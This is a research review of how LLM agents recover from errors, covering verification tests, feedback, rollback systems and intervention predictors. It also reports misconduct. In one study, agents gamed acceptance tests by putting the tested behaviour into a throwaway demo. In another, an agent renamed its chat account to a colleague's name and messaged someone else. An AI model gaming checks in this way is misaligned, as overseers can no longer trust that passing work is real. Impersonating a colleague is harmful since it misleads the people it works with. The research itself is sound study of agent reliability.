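Their training experiment comes closer to testing the claim that reinforcement learning teaches self-correction. Further training with Reinforce++, a standard method that rewards the outcome of the whole task, reduced the number of errors Qwen3-8B made but hardly changed the share of them it repaired. The model's average score on the two tests rose from 39.6% to 41.3%, apparently because it made fewer errors.

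Li and Cai's own method gives the model practice at recovering. It finds places where an attempt went in circles or did worse than another attempt at the same task. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent continues from there. If $r_0$ is the original attempt's reward and $r_1$ is the reward after the hint, the new actions receive an advantage of

$$A = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_0}{\sigma},\, -1,\, 1\right),$$

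where $\sigma$ puts the rewards on a common scale and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. Actions that improve on the original attempt therefore become more probable. The method removes the hint before updating the model, so that the model learns to recover without one.

This raised the average score to 45.4%, but the share of wrong steps repaired was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with Reinforce++. After this recovery training, the model still left roughly four in five of its wrong steps unrepaired. Part of the gain again came from making fewer errors, and part from crediting individual actions more precisely, which raised the score to 43.2% without any recovery practice.

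## What outside checks and rollback add

A program crash reveals an error even if the agent did not suspect one. Some researchers conclude that reliable correction depends less on the model than on tests, tool errors, independent reviewers and saved copies of earlier states. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, write that coding agents are "only as reliable as the checks they can reach".

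Each of these aids supplies only part of a correction:

| Aid | Detects an error | Shows where it is | Offers a way back | Typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test written by someone else | Yes | If it names the failing behaviour | No | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Test written by the agent | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Assumptions that the test and the code share |
| Error message from a tool | Yes, at once | Often | No | A valid action on the wrong object |
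| Independent reviewer | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Facts missing from the record, and mistakes the reviewer would also make |
| Saved state | No | No | Yes | Effects outside the saved files |

The settings-file agent got no tool error because editing a leftover file is a valid action. Its own test passed because the test read that same file. A saved state would have let the agent undo everything, but nothing indicated that it should.

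Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for later work. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In CRITIC, a model checks its answer with tools such as a search engine. In self-debugging, a model runs its program and uses the result to repair the code. Much of the benefit came from the outside information. In the benchmark by Tie and colleagues, Reflexion raised average accuracy on HotpotQA by 7.2 points with tools and lowered it by 11.2 points without them. Tools did not always help, however, as CRITIC lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 points.

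### Tests that share the agent's mistake

Cuadron and Gupta gave ten current agents chains of 20 requests in real Python projects. Each request built on the code left from the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work, but the agents didn't see the results. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

The agents usually stopped once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. After a missed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often as on sound code. Once hidden tests had confirmed the earlier work, agents did almost as well building on their own code as on the human developers' code, so the quality of their code wasn't the main problem. But when asked whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time.

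Each request in that study opened a fresh conversation, so the agents had no memory of their earlier work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept one session open while ten agents extended a software feature in stages, and the results were no better. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. They passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed and 22.6% if it had failed. Their own tests rarely covered earlier stages, and in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

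Language models wrote the specifications in both studies, so unclear instructions may have caused some of these failures. Both teams screened for unclear instructions. In *BOBA*, two models working from the developers' own code solved 78% of the requests between them, and the researchers rewrote or reviewed the rest.

Writing more tests doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review, describes a study in which agents trying to fix real bugs wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on those they solved. Prompting them to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that a bad test can also do harm. If the test expects the wrong result, correct code will fail it, and the agent may then break the code while trying to fix it.

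Tests written by someone else avoid the assumption that an agent's own tests share with its code, but they still check only the behaviour they exercise. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library. When they could run the acceptance tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing.

### How well models use correct feedback

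*FeatureArc* distinguishes three kinds of feedback a user might give after a failed stage: that it failed (detection), which behaviour is wrong (localisation), or how to fix it (repair). The *BOBA* experiments tested the first two. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their missed errors in one attempt when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. So at least half of the errors usually remained even with detection and some localisation supplied.

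Sending the bare message after every failed request raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. It also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point. Because the message came only after real failures, these gains show what a check with no false alarms would add. A similar stopping rule inflated the results of early self-correction studies.

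In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models with nearly ideal feedback. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times. All five models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback.

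The five included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. On the AIME 2024 problems, the thinking version started at about 50%, compared with 20 to 35% for the others, but it too levelled off well short of its ceiling. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to resistance to feedback. On one broad knowledge test, the share was similar with thinking (62.8%) and without it (64.6%).

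"Resistance" is arguably too strong a word, because the category covers any failure to use clear feedback correctly, including when a model accepts an explanation and then makes an arithmetic mistake. The percentages are shares of the errors that remained, so they don't show which version incorporated feedback more readily.

Reinforcement learning may make some models worse at revising. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls models trained on single answers "effective solvers but poor revisers". One such model repeated the same wrong answer on nearly 70% of the problems it failed five times in a row. Its only feedback was a request to try again, which indicated that the answer was wrong without identifying the error.

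The form of the feedback matters too. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models incorporated new corrections less well as a conversation grew longer. Editing the faulty passage and letting the model continue from there worked better than adding a comment at the end, probably because less of the outdated reasoning remained in the context.

### Going back to a saved state

Rollback removes stale material more thoroughly. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files at every model call. The agent decides when to go back, picks a saved point from a list, and writes a note to carry back, recording, for example, which ideas proved false. The system restores the context and files together, then adds the note and any from earlier rewinds.

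Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give the agent less control. In their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, the agent can only request a rollback, and a reviewer running on the same model decides. The reviewer also checks the run unprompted. If it lets the agent continue, it rates the urgency of the next check as $\rho$, between 0 and 1, and the next check comes after

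$$L = L_{\min} + (1 - \rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. The default limits are 4 and 8, so a worrying run gets another check after four steps and a promising one after eight.

Once the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector looks for the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure. It then picks the latest saved state in that stretch that is free of the problem, to preserve as much good work as possible. The memory kept after the rollback covers the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the rollback may have changed. For example, an agent that had picked up a key no longer holds it if the rollback has put the key back in a drawer.

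Both methods beat their alternatives on average:

| Method and model | Success without recovery method | Best rival recovery method | With rollback and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection, Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection, DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
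| Rollback-Induced Reflection, Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The AgentRewind rows cover 82 engineering tasks that the AgentRewind team assembled from existing benchmarks and rewrote. After each submission, an automated checker reported the first requirement the agent had failed. The checker therefore detected errors and partly located them, while rewinding let the agent return to an earlier state. Many of the tasks also involve operations that destroy data, which suits the method. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, rewinding scored 4.4 points higher than continuing without it.

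A fairer test of recovery started agents from identical copies of the states left by 50 failed runs. Agents that could rewind finished 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

With GPT-5.4, removing the notes cut success from 87.8% to 51.2%, and restoring the context but not the files cut it to 43.9%. Both success rates are lower than with no rewind. In the second case, the agent probably acts as if its files still matched the restored context.

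Recovery methods can make an agent worse. In the DeepSeek-V3 row, all four rival methods scored below the plain agent, including one that also used rollback. On ScienceWorld, Rollback-Induced Reflection went back about once per task, compared with about three times for the rival that also used rollback. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, memory alone scored 70.5%, rollback alone 69.4%, and the two together 76.8%. The method lost only on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 2 points higher. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit left too few steps to benefit from going back.

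### When restoring files is enough

Zhuang and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.4 mini had to repair software that reads astronomical images, then catalogue a set of test files. Six of the files were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the software but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid images.

An agent that could only continue recreated the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. One that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and it failed in all 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point before it ran the catalogue program. It kept its repairs, recovered the six files, used the right setting and met all ten requirements. Restoring files was enough because all the damage was in the workspace.

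The Villanova study by Wang and colleagues describes a run that rollback could not have fully undone. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's files and context would leave the account renamed and the message delivered. The agent would have to take new actions to repair this, such as changing the name back and sending a correction. In a real company, the colleague might already have acted on the message.

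A restore can make things worse if it erases the agent's memory of sending a message, because the agent may send it again. The study cites research in which restored agents repeated payments. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request an identifier, so that the receiving service can reject duplicates. But an agent writes the request again from scratch, and the new version may not match the old one. AgentRewind doesn't rerun the steps before the restore point, but it can't undo network requests made after that point, so the agent depends on its note to know about them.

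Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, but checking can lower an agent's success rate. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a small safety model that reviewed every action and blocked those it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's barely changed. Reviewing only the few actions that can't be undone would presumably lower success rates less, but the researchers didn't test this.

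### Why a faulty plan survives a restore

Wang and colleagues at Villanova estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so it would have recurred after a restore.

Suppose the settings-file agent's plan names the leftover folder as the place to make the change. Restoring the agent to any point after it wrote the plan also restores the plan. Going back further removes it, but the same model with the same instructions will probably write a similar plan again. The context needs new information, which the notes in the two rollback systems are meant to supply. The notes might therefore fix some of the 56 runs that a plain restore would not.

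*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of the evidence for and against each possible repair. The record survives rollbacks, so a failed attempt can lower the priority of other repairs that depend on the same idea. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system raised the overall score on 113 terminal tasks by 5.1 points over simply continuing.

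An agent also has to recognize when to restore a saved state. For each run, the Villanova team listed the controls that would have both detected the error and reached it. Saved states met both conditions in one run, while an independent judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored met them in 70. A language model judged what would have happened, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In 92 of the runs, no action involved a shared or outside system, so the 35-in-95 estimate probably overstates how useful restoring would be for agents that send messages or spend money.

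### Waiting or stepping in

Agents repair many errors without help, so intervening can interrupt a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derive the same break-even rule for intervening as for reviewing a finished answer. Intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate when left alone is above $d/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the share of failures that intervention turns into successes and $d$ is the share of successes it turns into failures.

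One study trained a small model to predict failure during a run. Given one case from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, even the best version of this system cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5%, and no version helped the other two models. The clearest gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B's success rate rose 2.8 percentage points from 5.8%.

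In a pilot on ALFWorld, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%, so intervention would help only if the failure rate were above about 82%. But both rates partly reflect luck, because they compare separate runs of the same task. If an agent had a 10% chance of success on every task and the intervention did nothing, $r$ would be 10% and $d$ would be 90%. The net change in the success rate is a more reliable measure.

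It would make sense to step in only for errors the agent won't fix. ReCoF, a predictor that Duan and colleagues built from their recorded runs, is meant to identify those errors. Its main metric, Macro-F1, gives equal weight to errors the agent repaired and errors it didn't. A perfect score is 100%.

| Agent's model | Asking a language model directly | ReCoF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% |
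| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% |

The gain for Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than the variation between repeated versions of ReCoF. The gain for Kimi is larger, but the published percentages imply that its test set contained only 18 unrepaired errors.

Duan and colleagues ran no interventions, so their scores don't show whether acting on the predictions would help. That depends on how often an unnecessary intervention spoils a repair the agent would have made. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 makes 100 errors and would repair 66 of them. At its reported rates, ReCoF would flag about 22 of the other 34 and raise 8 false alarms. Suppose also that intervening fixes half of the errors the agent would have left. If a fifth of unnecessary interventions spoil a repair, intervening only when ReCoF flags an error gains about 9 repairs, and intervening every time gains about 4. If only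 a twentieth do, intervening every time is better, gaining about 14 repairs compared with about 11.

### Whether reasoning models need these aids less

Stronger models seem to need less feedback but make better use of it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in real responses without feedback and 89% with it. A small model went from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more percentage points, but feedback led the large model to resolve 63% of the problems it had left unresolved without it, compared with 36% for the small model.

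The AgentRewind results follow the same pattern. Rewinding removed about 68% of GPT-5.4's failures and 26% of GPT-5.4 mini's. Rollback-Induced Reflection removed between 13% and 18% of failures for all three models, with no clear trend.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. The agent studies don't run the same agent with reasoning on and off, each with and without the outside check. *Feedback Friction* compared one model with thinking on and off, but only on questions with known answers. Reasoning might help an agent interpret a failed test or explain the failure away. Current reasoning models still need outside checks on long tasks, since even Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the *BOBA* tests, left a third of its chains incomplete.
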